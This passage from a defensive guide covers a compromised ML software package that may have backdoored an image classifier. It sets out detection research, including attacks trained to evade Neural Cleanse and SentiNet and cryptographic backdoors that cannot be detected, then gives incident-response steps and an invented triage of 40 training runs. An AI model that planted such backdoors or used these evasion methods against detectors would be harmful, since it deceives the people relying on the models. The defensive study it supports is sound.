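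The team has to balance how independent the two environments are against how exactly their results can match. If both environments contain the same poisoned wheel, the results will match and the comparison will miss the poisoning. If the team compiles PyTorch itself for the second environment, the results may differ because of rounding, even though nobody has tampered with either copy.

Replacing one component at a time avoids much of this. A package like fsspec handles files and does no arithmetic for the model, so the team can swap the suspect version for an older one and expect training to produce identical parameters. If the parameters differ, the team can compare the saved states to find the first step where the runs diverge. When replacing PyTorch itself, the team has to accept small differences and look for large ones, as in the loss test.

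#### Comparing models that can't match exactly

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for cases where training cannot be repeated exactly. In its scenario, a consumer protection authority orders a model from a training service and wants to know whether the service added a backdoor. The authority knows the training data and recipe. It trains 14 clean models and 14 with backdoors on its own trusted machines, and measures how far each model's outputs are from those of the clean models. It then sets the distance threshold that best separates the two groups and applies it to the service's model.

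The poisoned models in these tests put a whole category of unrelated images into one of the normal classes, so the backdoors had no pattern that a detector could search for. The table gives Youden's J, the share of backdoored models caught plus the share of clean models accepted, minus 1. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect method scores 1. Adversarial training, here at the milder of two strengths, means training on slightly distorted images to make the model more robust.

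| Method | CIFAR-10, normal training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Imagenette, normal training | Imagenette, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with own models, using test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| SCALE-UP detector, best variant | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| K-Arm detector | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With 28 models, a score of 0.86 means two mistakes. These are good results, but the small image collections make the task easier than many real ones.

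The classifier's team knows its data and training recipe, as the method requires, but it must train the reference models in a clean environment. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that a comparison model trained on clean data still gets the backdoor if the altered code is installed. Training 28 models also takes far more compute than training one replacement. The method therefore suits a team that has to prove that tampering took place, or one that buys its training from somebody else.

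### Backdoor detection on finished models

If retraining is too expensive, the team can search the finished model for a backdoor. The largest test of such methods was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe two main approaches:

- **Weight analysis** looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has similar models for comparison. It becomes much less effective on large ones.
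- **Trigger inversion** works backwards from the model to find an input pattern that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs far more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme.

Neither approach transferred easily between images and text. Detectors also found "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses a model picks up from ordinary data without any attacker. For example, a classifier may rely on grass to recognise cows. A positive result is therefore a good reason to stop using a model, but it doesn't prove that somebody poisoned the software. Reese and colleagues call the traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models because there are too many possible inputs and triggers.

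The classifier is small enough for both approaches, but published success rates are a poor guide to how well either would work on it. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Researchers had tested more than 73% of the defences on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% on full ImageNet. They had almost never tested a defence against an attacker who knew about it. When Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, the defences' effectiveness varied widely with the set-up and fell substantially on harder data and against less obvious attacks.

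According to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), public test collections rarely change after release, so a detector tuned to them can look reliable but still fail against a backdoor in the model's structure or one that a compiler added.

Attackers who control the training code can also train the model to deceive a particular detector. In 2020, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did this to evade Neural Cleanse, which searches for small triggers, and SentiNet, which looks for image regions that dominate the model's answer. They also defeated gradient shaping, a training method that limits the influence of unusual examples. The backdoor worked more than 99% of the time in all three tests, and accuracy on normal images fell by at most 0.9 percentage points.

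#### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Better detectors can't fully solve the problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes two backdoor constructions, with proofs based on standard cryptographic assumptions. In the first, the backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid digital signature. Without the attacker's private key, a tester who can only query the model has no practical way to find such an input.

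In the second construction, which is closer to software poisoning, the attacker uses the prescribed training algorithm and the correct data but controls the random numbers. For one specific family of learning methods, based on random features, nobody can detect the resulting backdoor efficiently, even with full access to the parameters and training data. The proof doesn't cover ordinary networks like the classifier's. It also applies only to inspecting the finished model, so the seed comparison described earlier could still expose an altered random number generator.

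Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that a defender can learn the rule that defines a backdoor's trigger if the model learned that rule only from the labels of poisoned examples. The defender can do this by running the same training procedure on the same number of labelled examples. Tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters supported this.

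The result is of limited help to a defender because it covers reconstructing the trigger rule rather than detecting a backdoor, and the defender needs examples of inputs that activate the backdoor. It also excludes backdoors that enter through the random numbers or the parameters, both of which altered training software can control. A team that has used a malicious package therefore shouldn't keep a model merely because a detector found nothing.

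### Isolating, replacing and rebuilding

When PyTorch Lightning's publisher discovered the two malicious releases of April 2026, it told users to assume their environment was compromised, replace all exposed credentials immediately, rebuild affected systems from a known clean state, pin version 2.6.1 and review their logs (OSV, *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions*, 2026). The text of OSV's record mentions versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, but the record lists only 2.6.3 as affected, so a scanner that relies on that list could miss 2.6.2.

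For the classifier's team, the order of work matters:

1. **Isolate the machines.** The team disconnects every machine that installed the package, including build servers and developers' computers. It leaves them switched on until somebody has copied their memory and disks, because a restart erases any changes that existed only in memory.
2. **Replace the credentials.** Somebody cancels the old keys and creates new ones from a machine that never had the package. Keys for publishing software and uploading images come first, since an attacker can use them to poison more components. The team then searches the logs for any use of the old keys.
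3. **Rebuild.** The team installs new servers from original media and builds a new container image from a lock file that predates the malicious package. It deletes the package from its mirror and empties all build and compiler caches. Backups from after the first installation may contain the attacker's changes, so it doesn't restore software from them.
4. **Run the known-answer tests** in the new environment before training anything.

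The Lightning advisory gives no instructions for models. Rebuilding the servers does not remove any backdoor from a model, so the team has to trace the models separately.

### Finding the affected models

If the run records are complete, the team can search them for the digest of the malicious file and list every run whose lock file or container image contained that file. The team then adds any later model that started from an affected model's parameters. If the suspect software shrank the photographs or labelled new ones, the damage may also have spread through the data, so the list should include every run that used those files.

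The team can then sort the models into three groups:

- **Keep** a model if its record shows no affected component and it was trained before the attacker could have gained access.
- **Test** a model if the component was absent but the attacker might have used stolen credentials to change something else.
- **Retrain or retire** a model if the component was present, or if nobody can show that it was absent.

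If the malware is known to steal credentials, testing may be enough for a model that took months to train, provided independent researchers have analysed all the malicious code and found that it neither touched models nor downloaded anything more. The classifier is easy to replace, so its team should retrain it rather than try to repair it, since Reese and colleagues describe the complete removal of a backdoor as an unsolved problem. If the package arrived partway through a long run, the team can continue in the new environment from a checkpoint saved before that point.

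### Forty training runs

In this invented example, the team has trained the classifier every Monday from 5 January to 5 October 2026, for a total of 40 runs. On 8 October, it learns that one release of fsspec secretly altered PyTorch's loss function. The malicious release appeared on 13 May, between runs 19 and 20. The team added it to the lock file before run 23 and replaced it with a clean release before run 32. Runs 34 and 37 started from the parameters of run 31.

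| Runs | Situation | Decision with complete records | Decision without records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | The malicious release didn't exist yet | Keep 19 | Keep 19, if other evidence confirms their dates |
| 20–22 | The lock file still had an older release | Keep 3 | Retrain or retire 3 |
| 23–31 | The malicious release was installed | Retrain or retire 9 | Retrain or retire 9 |
| 34 and 37 | Clean software, but parameters from run 31 | Retrain or retire 2 | Retrain or retire 2 |
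| 32, 33, 35, 36 and 38–40 | Clean software, but possibly stolen credentials | Test 7 | Retrain or retire 7 |
| **Total** | | **Keep 22, test 7, retrain or retire 11** | **Keep 19, retrain or retire 21** |

Without records, the team knows only when the malicious release appeared, so all 21 later models are suspect. Any old container images it still has would show which version of fsspec they contained. But a clean image wouldn't clear run 37, because the image doesn't show where the starting parameters came from. File dates are weak evidence for the first 19 runs, since anyone with access to the server can change the dates. A dated copy in a backup that the server couldn't alter is stronger evidence.

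For the seven models in the test group, the team replays parts of each training run on a clean server with the same type of GPU. The replay should always include the last part of the run, because an attack may not start until late in training. By the formula given earlier for random checks, replaying 44 steps gives a 99% chance of including an altered one if the attacker changed a tenth of the steps in the run. The team also runs a backdoor detector and rejects any model that fails either check.

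Most of the 40 models are probably no longer in use and don't need replacing. Suppose that six still are, from runs 12, 21, 29, 34, 38 and 40, and that each run takes ten hours:

| | Complete records | No records |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 12, 21 | 12 |
| Test | 38, 40 | None |
| Retrain | 29, 34 | 21, 29, 34, 38, 40 |
| Training time | 20 hours, plus the tests | 50 hours |

The team also needs complete records to know which seed, settings and photographs to use for the replacements. Without those records, a new model may behave differently from the old one for harmless reasons, so the team can't tell whether the old one had been poisoned.

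While the replacements train, the services that used models 29 and 34 can go back to the model from run 22, the last run before the malicious package arrived. The signatures on the retired models remain valid, so the team adds the models' digests to a list of files that its servers refuse to load. It keeps one offline copy of each model for investigators and notifies anyone outside the company who received either model.
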